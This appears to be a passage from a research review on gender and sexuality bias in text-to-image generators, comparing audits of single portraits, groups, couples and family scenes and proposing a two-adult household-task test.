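The claim that pairs reveal a hidden bias depends on the single portraits as much as on the pairs. Wan and Chang had three portraits for each job, so a job's share of women could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Their finding that DALL-E 3 goes against the stereotype when it draws a CEO alone is based on three portraits, two of women and one of a man. Pooling all 120 portraits makes the totals steadier but reveals little about any one job. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) audited DALL-E 3 and three other generators using 50 portraits for each of 30 professions.

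Larger studies of medical leaders found the opposite of Wan and Chang's baseline. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, 86.5% of DALL-E's 400 portraits of US hospital executives showed men, compared with 69.5% for Midjourney and 50.3% for Google's Imagen. In the single portraits that Beldagli and colleagues collected in 2025, DALL-E 3 also showed 94% of department heads as men. But *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared three generators' images of critical care doctors and found that DALL-E 3 drew the highest proportion of women.

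The studies may disagree because they used different job titles and prompts, or because OpenAI changed the product between them. DALL-E 3's tendency to draw bosses as women when alone and as men in pairs may not be stable. If a generator already draws nearly every boss as a man, an auditor doesn't need a paired test to discover the bias.

Single portraits can also show whether rank affects the gender shown, if the same profession appears at several levels. The next table averages Beldagli and colleagues' results for three kinds of department head and three kinds of trainee, with 100 portraits of each role from each generator.

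| Generator | Men among department heads | Men among trainees | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 75% | 38% | 37 |
| DALL-E 3 | 94% | 91% | 3 |
| Leonardo AI | 76% | 73% | 3 |
| Gemini | 57% | 86% | −29 |

Only Midjourney clearly followed the stereotype of a male boss and a female junior. DALL-E 3 drew men at both levels, so its images were severely imbalanced but differed little by rank. Gemini showed trainees as men more often than their bosses. The averages also hide differences between departments. Midjourney showed 44% of the heads of anaesthesia as men, but at least 90% of the heads of the other two departments. Even the direction of the skew differed among the four products, though all were tested on one field of medicine in the same two months, which is a good reason not to extend a result for DALL-E 3 to all generators.

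### Would other generators give the same result?

Stable Diffusion 2, the other generator that Wan and Chang tried, could not draw most of the pairs. Models of that family often attach a description to the wrong figure, as *DebFilter* (2026), a paper on a bias-correction method, also describes. Newer models can draw scenes with several people, so this obstacle has mostly gone, but there appears to be no published repeat of the PST on one of them.

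Single-portrait studies suggest which models would be worth testing on pairs. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined hospital jobs in six open models, all of which drew every nurse as a woman. Five of them also drew 92% to 100% of surgeons as men. Their gap between surgeons and nurses is already close to its maximum in single portraits, so pairing the two could hardly raise the score. The sixth model, FLUX, drew 83% of hospital directors as women, similar to DALL-E 3's single portraits in the PST. Testing FLUX on pictures of a director with a nurse would show whether its women directors are also replaced by men.

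A generator that draws mostly men might shift the other way, toward women, when it draws pairs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four Stable Diffusion models and found that men made up 76.4% of single portraits overall and 57.6% even in historically female occupations. If such a model also tends to mix genders in pairs, adding a second person would add more women, perhaps mostly in the female-stereotyped jobs. The total score would rise as it did for DALL-E 3, but because of the female-stereotyped jobs rather than the male-stereotyped ones.

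Recent commercial products also have different gender defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two of them with prompts such as "a person" and found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men. When the prompt was "someone", GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly women. Because one word can change the default, an auditor would need to compare one-person and two-person prompts in several wordings before attributing any change to the second role.

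### Doctors, nurses, teachers and patients

Evidence on other unequal pairs is mostly informal. Hadas Kotek's blog post *text to image models ethics* compares 15 pairs of jobs in Stable Diffusion, including doctor and nurse, school principal and teacher, and professor and teaching assistant. The executive was the only figure who broke the gender stereotype. Kotek also noticed that the cake decorator and the teaching assistant both looked like girls, while no job produced a boy, so some women may also look junior because of their apparent age. But Kotek made a separate portrait for each role and showed the first usable result, so the pictures show stereotypes about individual jobs but not how the model depicts, say, a principal and a teacher in the same scene.

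*Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* examines people in the same picture. The researchers gave Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT-4 prompts such as "Nurse taking care of a patient" in December 2023 and repeated them in April 2024. The nurses were always women, and they held patients' hands and comforted them instead of giving medical treatment. But when the researchers asked for a critical care nurse treating a patient, the nurse was a man.

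The second prompt changed "taking care of" to "treating" and added "critical", so either change could have produced the male nurse. The researchers also judged the images by eye and gave no rates. Still, both prompts put a nurse at a patient's bedside, and the nurse's gender changed along with the task. The PST doesn't measure whether gender varies with the task. An audit of doctors and nurses, or of teachers and pupils, would therefore have to vary the task as well as the job titles.

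## Do groups of colleagues and newer models show the same skew?

Groups of people who share a job are skewed towards men in some models and nearly balanced in others. In a 2026 benchmark of such groups, about 80% of the people drawn by the open model FLUX.1-dev were of one gender, almost certainly male. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 drew nearly equal numbers of men and women in groups of software engineers, although its single portraits were almost all of men. Newer models are not consistently less skewed than older ones, but most of the evidence comes from single portraits.

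### Thirty occupations, two to four people

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön built their benchmark to test a correction method, but they also ran both models without correction. Of the 30 jobs in their same-job prompts, half were stereotypically male, such as driver and CEO, and half stereotypically female, such as librarian and hairdresser. The table shows the uncorrected results, from 4,500 images per model.

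| Model | Within-image entropy (race and gender) | Deviation ratio (gender) | Equivalent gender split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.524 | 0.608 | 80 to 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.549 | 0.367 | 68 to 32 |

FLUX's deviation ratio of 0.608 means a gap of about 61 percentage points between the two genders, so the larger share is (1 + 0.608) / 2 = 0.804, or about 80%. The ratio does not show which gender had the larger share. But drivers, farmers, CEOs and several other jobs were each at least 99% one gender, and women could make up 80% of the total only if nearly all of these jobs were almost entirely female.

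The entropy scores are a poor measure of gender skew because they also count differences in race. The analysts in FLUX's images, for example, had an entropy of 0.563, above the model's average, but their gender deviation was 1.000, the maximum.

These results also bear on why DALL-E 3 seemed to draw one man and one woman in most of Wan and Chang's unequal pairs. FLUX does not do this when both people have the same job. If its pairs had the same 80-to-20 split as its larger groups, at most 39% of them could show a man with a woman. A tendency to mix genders therefore can't be assumed for every generator. It is unknown whether FLUX would mix genders if the prompt included a second job title.

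### What a single figure for 30 jobs can hide

Pooling the jobs can make a model look more balanced than it is. If a model drew only men as drivers and only women as hairdressers, with equal numbers of each, the pooled deviation would be 0 even though every picture followed the stereotype.

For FLUX, the average deviation per job is about 0.71, compared with 0.608 when all the jobs are pooled and opposite skews cancel out. The comparison is rough because the scores for individual jobs appear to use one gender label per picture instead of one per face. Still, the small difference suggests that most of the jobs were skewed in the same direction.

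FLUX's groups skewed male even for many of the stereotypically female jobs. If women had been the majority in all 15 of those jobs, the same scores would give a pooled deviation of about 0.17, or 59% men, compared with the measured 80%. Clerks, tailors and auditors, all on the stereotypically female list, were each at least 97% one gender. Assistants and counsellors were the most balanced, at 54 to 46. FLUX's main fault in these groups is therefore that it shows too few women in most jobs, more than that it divides jobs neatly into men's and women's work.

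Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large looks better, with 68% men and 32% women overall, but it has no published scores for individual jobs, and the overall split doesn't show how sharply it divides jobs by gender. A model would get the same result if it drew 68% men in every job, or if it drew only men in the 15 stereotypically male jobs and 63% women in the other 15.

### Pictures of software engineers

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested pictures of the kind a lecturer might put on a slide. They wrote 25 prompts based on topics from four software engineering courses at three US universities. One was for "an agile team in a software engineering company", and another was for an engineer debugging a project. GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 each produced ten pictures per prompt, 500 in all, and two annotators labelled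 everyone in them.

The totals below add up the study's counts for nine topics. "Unclear" covers people who looked androgynous or were not clearly visible.

| Model and type of picture | Men | Women | Unclear | Men among those with a clear gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, one person | 125 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| GPT Image 2, several people | 240 | 212 | 8 | 53% |
| Imagen 4, one person | 87 | 18 | 9 | 83% |
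| Imagen 4, several people | 507 | 156 | 125 | 76% |

GPT Image 2 drew almost all men in single portraits but a near balance of men and women in groups. Imagen 4's gender ratio barely changed between portraits and groups. Among people in its groups whose gender was clear, there were more than three men for every woman, and men would still be 64% of everyone shown if all the people in the unclear category were women. In pictures about workplace culture, Imagen 4 drew 159 men and 19 women.

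Entezami and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both models are more balanced in groups than in single portraits. For groups, they found no significant male preference in GPT Image 2 and a weak one in Imagen 4, with a Cramér's V of 0.25 compared with 0.65 for Imagen 4's single portraits. Cramér's V measures how strongly two classifications are related, from 0 to 1. Calculating it from the published counts, with gender and topic as the classifications, gives values close to both of these. If the paper calculated it this way, V measures how much the share of men varies between topics, and a generator that drew 90% men for every topic would score 0. The low value for Imagen 4's groups is therefore not evidence that those groups are nearly balanced.

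The change in GPT Image 2 may also be partly due to the topics. Its pictures of databases, debugging and testing all showed one person, while its pictures of management and workplace culture all showed several. Only two topics produced both solo and group pictures. For the use of AI, all ten people drawn alone were men, compared with 22 of the 39 in groups. For individual programming, all 64 people drawn alone were men, and the few groups contained eight men, four people of unclear gender and no women. A stronger test would keep the activity the same and change only the number of people.

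### An even headcount can still hide a male leader

GPT Image 2's balanced groups do not contradict the tests of unequal pairs, because men held 75% of the stereotypically male jobs in the PST even though DALL-E 3's pairs were balanced too. A prompt for an agile team gives everyone a similar job title, but the picture may still show one person presenting and the others listening. If every team had two men and two women, the scores for overall balance and gender mixing would both be perfect, even if the person at the whiteboard was always a man.

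Entezami and colleagues recorded each person's gender but not what the person was doing, so their data cannot show whether GPT Image 2 does this. To find out, annotators could go back to the same pictures and record who is speaking, who is at the keyboard and who is watching.

Another experiment in the same study, which used language models and no pictures, shows how a balanced group can be divided unequally. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 assigned classes of 28 students to four software teams. Each class had equal numbers of typically male and female names, and some students had skills that suited two teams equally well. For students suited to both core development and interface design, the odds that GPT-5.2 chose core development were 2.8 times as high for a male name as for a female one. At that ratio, if a woman had a 50% chance of joining core development, a man with the same skills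 would have a 74% chance. The ratio was 2.5 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for DeepSeek.

In GPT Image 2's single portraits, all nine women appeared in pictures about user interfaces, where they made up almost half of the people. Language models and an image generator thus associated women with the same kind of software work. A further audit could check whether the women in GPT Image 2's mixed teams are also the ones holding the design sketches.

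### Does adding people reduce the skew?

Other studies also found a lower share of men in groups than in single portraits. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence When Representing Cardiologists* (2024) tested DALL-E 3 in March 2024 with 32 single portraits and 12 group pictures. All the single portraits showed men, while the group pictures showed 91 men and 20 women (82% men).

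The group prompts asked for ten cardiologists at a coffee shop, at a bar or on an expert panel, or for five discussing a difficult case. Images of a panel or case discussion could show who speaks and who listens, but the reviewers recorded only gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone. Only the portrait prompts asked for a "typical" cardiologist or heart surgeon, and that word may have encouraged stereotyped images. The number of people may therefore not fully explain the difference between 100% and 82% men.

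The researchers estimate that women make up between 12% and 26% of the groups, and note that this range includes women's share of real cardiologists in Australia, about 15%. Because the 111 people came from only 12 pictures, the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The next table compares these results with OpenAI's own evaluations and the software engineering study. It shows men as a share of the people whose gender was clear.

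| Generator and subject | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, OpenAI's prompts | 86% | 64% |
| ChatGPT's 2025 generator, OpenAI's prompts | 79% | 56% |
| DALL-E 3, cardiologists | 100% | 82% |
| GPT Image 2, software engineering | 93% | 53% |
| Imagen 4, software engineering | 83% | 76% |

In every row, men's share is lower in groups, by 7 to 40 points. But all the starting points are heavily male, so the table doesn't show whether adding people would bring more men into mostly female pictures, as it did in the PST. None of the comparisons used prompts that differed only in the number of people.

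OpenAI also reported the share of prompts that produced more than one gender over 20 attempts. For prompts about individuals, the share was 35% with DALL-E 3 and 46% with its 2025 successor. For prompts about groups, it was 95% and 100%. Groups pass this test much more easily because a single mixed picture can be enough. A prompt that produced one woman and 59 men over 20 pictures of three people would count the same as one that produced 30 of each.

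### Have newer models improved?

The clearest comparison over time is *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which used single-person prompts and collected 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men's share was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium.

The study also measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split. The average distance was 28.9 percentage points in version 1.5, 31.5 and 32.5 in the next two models, and 29.1 in SD 3 Medium. By this measure, SD 3 Medium was about as skewed as the oldest model, even though it drew more women overall.

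These two results are consistent because SD 3 Medium added women almost entirely in historically female occupations. Men's share of the images in those occupations fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in SD 3 Medium. In historically male occupations, the published totals imply that it fell only from 96.5% to 95.0%. The gap in men's share between the two groups therefore grew from 31 to 50 percentage points. The newer model shows a more balanced number of men and women overall but divides occupations more sharply by gender. It is also closer to US employment figures, in which women hold about 81% of the jobs in the historically female group and 20% in the historically male group. Whether this is an improvement depends on the reference distribution used.

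Men's share also fell for some individual jobs and rose for others. SD 3 Medium drew 45% of teachers as men, down from at least 76% in the three earlier models, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80% to 88%. Its results also varied more with the wording of the prompt. Across five phrasings of the same request, the standard deviation in men's share averaged 13.3 points, compared with 9.6 in version 1.5.

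*Beyond the Prompt* also tested single portraits, using more recent open models and hospital jobs. The table lists its six models by release date and shows men's share of the portraits in each job. It omits nursing, where every model drew only women.

| Model | Released | Surgeons | Cardiologists | Hospital directors | Paramedics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 97% | 93% | 82% | 63% |
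| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 23% | 73% | 17% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 92% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | April 2025 | 100% | 96% | 43% | 93% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | September 2025 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 100% |

Newer models show no steady improvement here either. The two newest drew every surgeon as a man, and both drew more male paramedics than the oldest did. The models come from different developers, so the table cannot show how any one company's models changed.

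Each percentage is an average over five phrasings of the prompt, and the adjective could make a large difference. FLUX drew 5% of surgeons as men when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait and 67% when it asked for a "corporate" one. For paramedics in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the corresponding figures were 21% and 94%. The adjectives made little difference in Qwen-Image, except in its pictures of paramedics.

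The study added the word "portrait" because the prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group. Audits of single-person images therefore leave out some pictures a user would get from the simplest prompt.

FLUX's results also show why one audit cannot establish a model's gender balance. FLUX drew mostly women in hospital portraits and about 80% men in groups from 30 occupations, while *BAFIS* (2026) found almost equal numbers of men and women across prompts for 151 occupations. The audits tested mostly different jobs, which may explain more of the disagreement than the number of people in each image does. Physician was the only medical job in the group benchmark, and FLUX drew about 82% of people there as one gender, probably men. That is not far from its 73% for cardiologists in portraits.

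### Commercial models from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on how commercial generators have changed over time comes mostly from separate snapshots. *Newer Is Not Fairer* includes a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 single-person images for each of five jobs. Men made up 70 of the 100 people shown, including all 20 construction workers, compared with about 84% for the same five jobs in the Stable Diffusion models. The study's plan was to choose the jobs in which the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped, which tends to make GPT-image-1 look less skewed by comparison.

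Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for the prompts that didn't mention a job in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, while Google's Imagen 4 drew mostly men for the software engineering prompts. The prompts are too different to show whether Google's models changed or the profession caused the difference.

OpenAI's evaluations from March 2025 are the only ones here that test an older and a newer model with the same group prompts. Men's share of the people in groups fell from 64% with the older model to 56% with the newer one, a modest improvement. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report tests for harmful content, such as sexual and violent images, but not the gender balance of the people in the models' images.

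## How are couples, parents and carers depicted?

Image generators tend to show women in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work, but that evidence comes from images in which everyone has the same gender. Much less is known about how they depict a man and a woman at home together. In one study, a "romantic couple" was a man and a woman about 97% of the time. There appears to be no published count of who cooks, who holds the baby, or who sits while the other person works.

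### Household tasks in 2.3 million pictures

Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest study of everyday scenes. They gave 3,217 gender-neutral prompts to five models, generated 200 pictures per prompt with each model, and calculated the shares of women and men for each prompt. Household scenes followed common stereotypes. Scenes of care and contact with other people mostly showed women, while scenes of technical and physical work mostly showed men. Women were also underrepresented in activities involving money.

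The analysis covered 2,293,295 pictures, about 71% of the total, and excluded any that showed men and women together. It would therefore include a picture of two women cooking together but not one of a husband and wife doing so.

This matters most for scenes that often include a couple. As an invented example, suppose a model draws 200 pictures of "a person feeding a baby". Sixty show a woman alone with the baby, 20 show a man alone with the baby, and 120 show both parents. The filter removes the 120, and women make up 75% of the rest. The result would be 75% whether the mother does the feeding in all of the removed pictures or in half of them.

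### A romantic couple is nearly always a man and a woman

*Fair Diffusion*, a 2023 paper on a method for correcting bias, noted that the couples Stable Diffusion generated tended to be young and heterosexual. It presented its images only as illustrations and gave no counts.

For *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) generated 160 pictures for each of 30 prompts, starting with "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9 of a romantic couple". Other prompts added a place, a nationality, an age or a family. The table converts some of the published percentages back into numbers of pictures. "Non-binary" means at least one person looked non-binary to the researchers, and "other" means the picture had the wrong number of adults.

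| Romantic couple | Man and woman | Two women | Two men | Non-binary | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 155 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On vacation | 158 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | 156 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| With their family | 142 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| At a Pride Parade | 120 | 17 | 11 | 12 | 0 |

Even in pictures set at a Pride parade, three quarters of the couples were a man and a woman. Nationality made almost no difference, although the researchers chose five countries where acceptance of LGBTQ+ people varies widely. The number of man-and-woman couples ranged from 153 when the prompt specified Moroccan couples to 158 when it specified Japanese ones. The results for the family prompt look more varied than they are because 12 of the pictures showed one adult or more than two. Of the 148 pictures with two adults, 96% showed a man and a woman, about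 the same as for the basic prompt.

The basic prompt produced 155 mixed couples and five pairs of women, so women are 52% of the people shown (165 women and 155 men). This balance comes from the assumption that a couple is a man and a woman, which a headcount alone would not reveal. In FLUX.1-dev's images of groups who shared a job, by contrast, about 80% of the people were of one gender. The relationship named in the prompt may affect the gender balance as much as the number of people does.

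*Exclusive Flux* used Fluxmania V, a modified version of FLUX from CivitAI, a site where users share image models. The original FLUX may behave differently. All 30 prompts contained the word "romantic", and none was for "a married couple" or "two parents". No comparable count appears to exist for those more ordinary prompts.

Leaving out the Pride parade, the 15 prompts that did not mention sexuality produced 53 same-sex couples in 2,400 pictures, or 2.2%. Of these couples, 41 were two women and 12 were two men. Whether 2.2% is too low depends on the reference distribution, and Vonderhaar and colleagues say they could not define an appropriate percentage. They do argue that it should be above zero, but the basic prompt produced no male couples.

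### Asking for two men or two women

The results are harder to defend when the prompt asks for a same-sex couple. A picture of a man and a woman is wrong for most of these prompts, so auditors can judge the results without a reference distribution.

| Wording in the prompt | Man and woman | Two women | Two men | Non-binary or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex couple | 132 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Same-gender couple | 148 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
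| Gay couple | 28 | 0 | 127 | 5 |
| Lesbian couple | 39 | 119 | 0 | 2 |
| Couple of two male-presenting people | 77 | 1 | 78 | 4 |
| Couple of two female-presenting people | 38 | 119 | 0 | 3 |
| Queer couple | 92 | 1 | 57 | 10 |

Prompts with "gay" or "lesbian" mostly produced same-sex couples, but prompts with "same-sex" failed in more than 80% of pictures and often produced pornographic images of a man and a woman. Vonderhaar and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn the meaning of the less common terms from its training data. "Two male-presenting people" also produced a man and a woman almost half the time, but that phrase is unusual too. A prompt for "two husbands" would better test whether the model does this even when the request is plain.

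The wording of a prompt also affects which same-sex couples appear. Neutral prompts produced more pairs of women than of men, but prompts with "queer" produced 57 pairs of men and one of women. *Fair Diffusion* similarly found that adding "homosexual" or "gay" to its instructions often produced two men, while "lesbian" could produce two women.

The couples also differed in appearance. About 97% of the lesbian couples were two conventionally feminine women. Of the men in gay couples, 54% were partly or fully nude, compared with 15% of those in heterosexual couples. The prompts may explain part of this gap. Based on the published percentages, about 94% of the male couples came from the prompts that described sexuality or gender, compared with 38% of the heterosexual couples. A fairer comparison would put both kinds of couple in the same setting, such as a kitchen, using prompts that differ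 only in the couple's genders.

### Twenty-four attempts at "intimacy"

Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 for five weeks and held weekly workshops with them. One artist entered the one-word prompt "intimacy" 24 times in DALL-E 3. It refused five times, and he reported that none of the results showed a same-sex couple. He placed the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, leaving gaps where the refused images would have been.

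Nineteen pictures are too few to establish how rarely DALL-E 3 draws same-sex couples. If it drew them 10% of the time, a set of 19 would still contain none about 14% of the time. The prompt also doesn't mention a couple, so some pictures might not have shown one. The test does show what one user got after repeated attempts, which the artist compared to the "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented".

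Refusals make such a test difficult to interpret. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19%, and sometimes refused a prompt it had accepted before. Another artist suspected that the filter checked the finished picture instead of the prompt. If so, the five refusals could have hidden same-sex couples that the model had drawn. An auditor who sees only the accepted pictures can't tell whether the model didn't draw such couples or the filter removed them.

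*Generated Straight*, a small informal test, prompted an image generator with plot summaries of lesbian films, leaving out the word "lesbian". Six of the 17 pictures showed a straight couple. The summary of *Imagine Me & You* described the couple as a graphic designer and a "free-spirited local", and the generator showed them as a man and a woman. Seventeen pictures from chosen films don't give a general rate, but this prompt gave the two partners contrasting descriptions, as a test of household roles would.

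The partners in a generated couple can also differ in age. In *AI struggles with gender and race*, Nover recounts a report from The Verge that Meta's image generator repeatedly refused to draw an Asian man with a white woman. When it drew an Asian woman with a white man, the man was much older. This is an anecdote about one product, and no larger count of age gaps in generated couples appears to exist.

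### Who holds the baby?

The best evidence on parents is qualitative. OECD's *Generative AI Tools Produce Racist and Sexist Stereotypes in Australian Imagery* (2025) records a study in which Curtin University researchers collected about 700 images from tools including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, using prompts about Australia and its people. "An Australian mother" typically produced a blonde white woman holding a baby in a calm domestic setting, although the prompt didn't mention a baby.

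The researchers also asked for "an Australian father", and one of those pictures showed a man with an iguana. Because the mothers and fathers came from separate prompts, these pictures can't show who holds the baby when both parents are present. Counting who does so in the pictures of families would show this, but the researchers described those pictures mainly in terms of race, class and sexuality. The families were overwhelmingly white, suburban and heterosexual. *Generative AI Glitches*, a related paper from Curtin, describes a similar tendency towards white, middle-class, heterosexual families.

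*Generative AI's Family Portraits of Whiteness* (2024) compares family portraits from three platforms, but it is a close reading of selected images and is mainly about race. These studies describe a similar default family, but they don't report rates or record what each parent is doing.

The same narrow picture of the family exists outside generated images. Getty Images' *We Are Family* reports that fewer than 1% of the company's most popular family pictures show LGBTQ+ families, and that the most common arrangement is two heterosexual parents with young children. Santonocito's *Cis-heteronormative couples in Google Images* (2026) found that image searches in Italy and Britain also favoured conventional couples. A generator trained on similar pictures could reproduce their defaults, but neither source tests whether this happens.

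Commercial products may change a prompt before the image model receives it. Roland Meyer, a media scholar quoted in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, found that DALL-E rewrote the prompt "give me a family". If a rewritten prompt specifies "a mother, a father and two children", the choice of a man and a woman comes from the rewriting step. If it specifies two fathers, the product's images may look more varied than those the image model would produce from the original prompt. Auditors of family images therefore need to keep the rewritten prompt whenever the product reveals it.

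### Family scenes in different countries

What viewers expect to see in a family picture depends partly on where they live. *CULTURALFRAMES*, a benchmark by Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), tests whether generators meet such expectations. Its 983 prompts are based on descriptions of local customs in ten countries. About 140 prompts concern family life, and these cover only nine countries because the source had too little about families in South Africa. The rest deal with greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, but many of them also describe families, such as one in which grandchildren touch their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple.

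The researchers generated one picture per prompt with each of four models: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image. Three people familiar with the country rated each picture, checking for things the prompt named and things someone from that culture would expect to see. In 44% of the ratings, the picture fell short of a full match.

AI-generated images can leave out family members named in the prompt. Researchers checked four pictures generated from the prompt "Chinese couple receiving parental blessings in traditional attire" and found the couple but no parents in any of them. The scene is about respect between generations, so omitting the parents removes the relationship it is meant to show. Counting men and women would not reveal this, since the couple could still be one man and one woman.

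Nayak and colleagues then had a language model add missing details, such as family members, objects and settings, to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country. FLUX's average score from an automatic judge rose from 7.3 to 8.4. That judge agreed only modestly with people (a correlation of 0.30 on how well pictures matched their prompts), so the gain is suggestive, and it doesn't show whether the added family members took stereotyped roles.

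Pictures can meet cultural expectations and still skew roles by gender. If raters consider it customary for women to serve a meal while men sit, they could give full marks to a picture of that scene. Ratings also differed between men and women in some countries. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well pictures matched their prompts, women in Chile gave an average of 0.80 and men 0.68, while women in China gave 0.60 and men 0.70. These averages cover all kinds of prompts, but they are a reason to have both men and women rate family scenes.

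The benchmark can't show whether a model assigns family roles consistently by gender because, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, it has only one picture per model for each prompt. Raters flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of pictures, depending on the model, but that range covers stereotypes of any kind, not specifically gender stereotypes in families.

Filters on images of children also make products harder to compare. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of its rules about depicting children, while GPT-Image blocked five. An audit of parents with babies could therefore compare a full set of pictures from one product with a filtered set from another. If the filter treats mothers and fathers differently, the missing pictures would bias the result.

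### Carers and the people they look after

In professional care, the clearest example is the prompt for a nurse taking care of a patient, which always produced female nurses. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* adds that DALL-E drew more Asian women in this role, so the stereotype may involve race as well as gender.

Studies of AI-generated images of older people have mostly looked at one person at a time. *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator’s depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer’s* used portrait prompts in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6 and recorded each person's sex, emotion, posture and surroundings. Such portraits can show whether a person with dementia looks sadder than a healthy one, but not who looks after whom. No published audit appears to have counted the genders of both people in scenes such as "a carer helping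 an older person eat". The older person's gender matters as much as the carer's, since a model might often show daughters caring for fathers but seldom sons caring for mothers.

### A test with two adults and two household tasks

A fairly small experiment could show how a generator divides housework between men and women. Each prompt would describe two adults of unstated gender, one doing a stereotypically female task and the other a stereotypically male one, for example "Two adults at home, one cooking dinner and the other repairing a tap". Ten tasks of each kind make 100 pairs. Writing each pair in both orders gives 200 prompts and keeps the total from being distorted if the generator links the first task mentioned to one gender.

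The auditor would run the same prompts with "two adults", "a married couple" and "two flatmates". If women cook more often in the married couples than among the flatmates, the word "married" has changed the division of work. As with pairs of jobs, the test would need controls: single-person pictures of each task, and pictures of pairs doing two tasks with the same gender stereotype, such as cooking and laundry.

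Labellers can identify each person by the task, so they don't have to rely on the model to put people on the requested side. They should record what each person is visibly doing and avoid guessing who is responsible for it, because Pessin and Munger found in an experiment with AI-generated rooms that viewers assign women more responsibility for cleaning. Pictures in which both people do the same task, or one stands idle, need their own category. The auditor should also keep refusals and pictures with unclear genders in the results. Some tasks should involve children and others should not, so that a strict filter doesn't block the whole comparison.

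For pictures with two clear genders and two clear tasks, there are four possible results. Let a be the number in which a woman does the stereotypically female task and a man does the other, b the number with those genders reversed, c the number with two women, and d the number with two men. Two scores are useful:

role gap = 100 × (a − b) / (a + b + c + d)

stereotyped share of mixed pairs = a / (a + b)

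The role gap equals the Stereotype Score for these pictures. The other score covers only pictures where a man and a woman divide the work. The invented results below show why both scores are needed.

| Model | a | b | c | d | Role gap | Stereotyped share of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only mixed couples | 144 | 48 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 75% |
| Half same-gender couples | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75% |

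Adding same-gender couples nearly halves the role gap, but women still do the stereotypically female task in three quarters of the mixed-gender couples. A developer could therefore reduce the gap by correcting the model's tendency to depict couples as heterosexual, without changing how men and women share the housework.

About 200 mixed pairs would give the auditor roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 60-to-40 split, if the pictures were independent. Many task pairs are better than one prompt repeated with 200 seeds. In Nayak and colleagues' test of FLUX, four pictures from one prompt were on average about as varied as 1.5 completely different ones. Pictures that share a task are also related, so the margin of error should come from resampling both tasks and pictures. The full test would need 600 pictures per generator, plus controls, which is fewer than the 800 that Wan and Chang used for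 pairs of occupations.

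## Who acts and who poses when men and women are given the same job?

When four open image generators drew men and women in the same job, each in a separate picture, the men were more often doing the work and the women were more often posing. Chakraborty and colleagues found this in November 2026 with an audit called POSE. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its size depends heavily on which AI model describes the pictures. If a man and a woman appear in one picture, viewers can also compare them directly, and one may look senior because of height, position or gaze even though both have the same job title.

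### How a picture shows rank without job titles

In *Gender Advertisements* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman grouped several hundred pictures, mostly magazine and newspaper advertisements, by what the men and women in them do. An advertisement has to make a situation clear at a glance and without sound. Goffman argued that advertisers therefore place people so that their positions in the picture match their social positions. The table lists the cues that matter most when a picture shows two or more people.

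| Cue | What to look for | Usual pattern in Goffman's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | Who is taller | The man, unless he has a lower social standing, such as a servant |
| Function ranking | Who directs a shared task | The man directs or performs it |
| Instruction | Who teaches whom | Men teach women |
| Touch | How hands meet objects | Women stroke or cradle objects instead of gripping them |
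| Lowered posture | Who lies down, sits lower, bends a knee or tilts the head | Women and children |
| Family group | Who stands apart | The father, a little outside the circle |
| Withdrawal | Who pays attention to the scene | The woman's mind drifts while the man beside her stays alert |

One of the pictures shows a family of four building a sandcastle. In MIT OpenCourseWare's description, the father pats the top into place while the mother, at the edge of the picture, helps their young son. The daughter is barely visible behind the mound. A headcount would be balanced, with two males and two females, and nobody has a job title, but the father is clearly in charge of the building.

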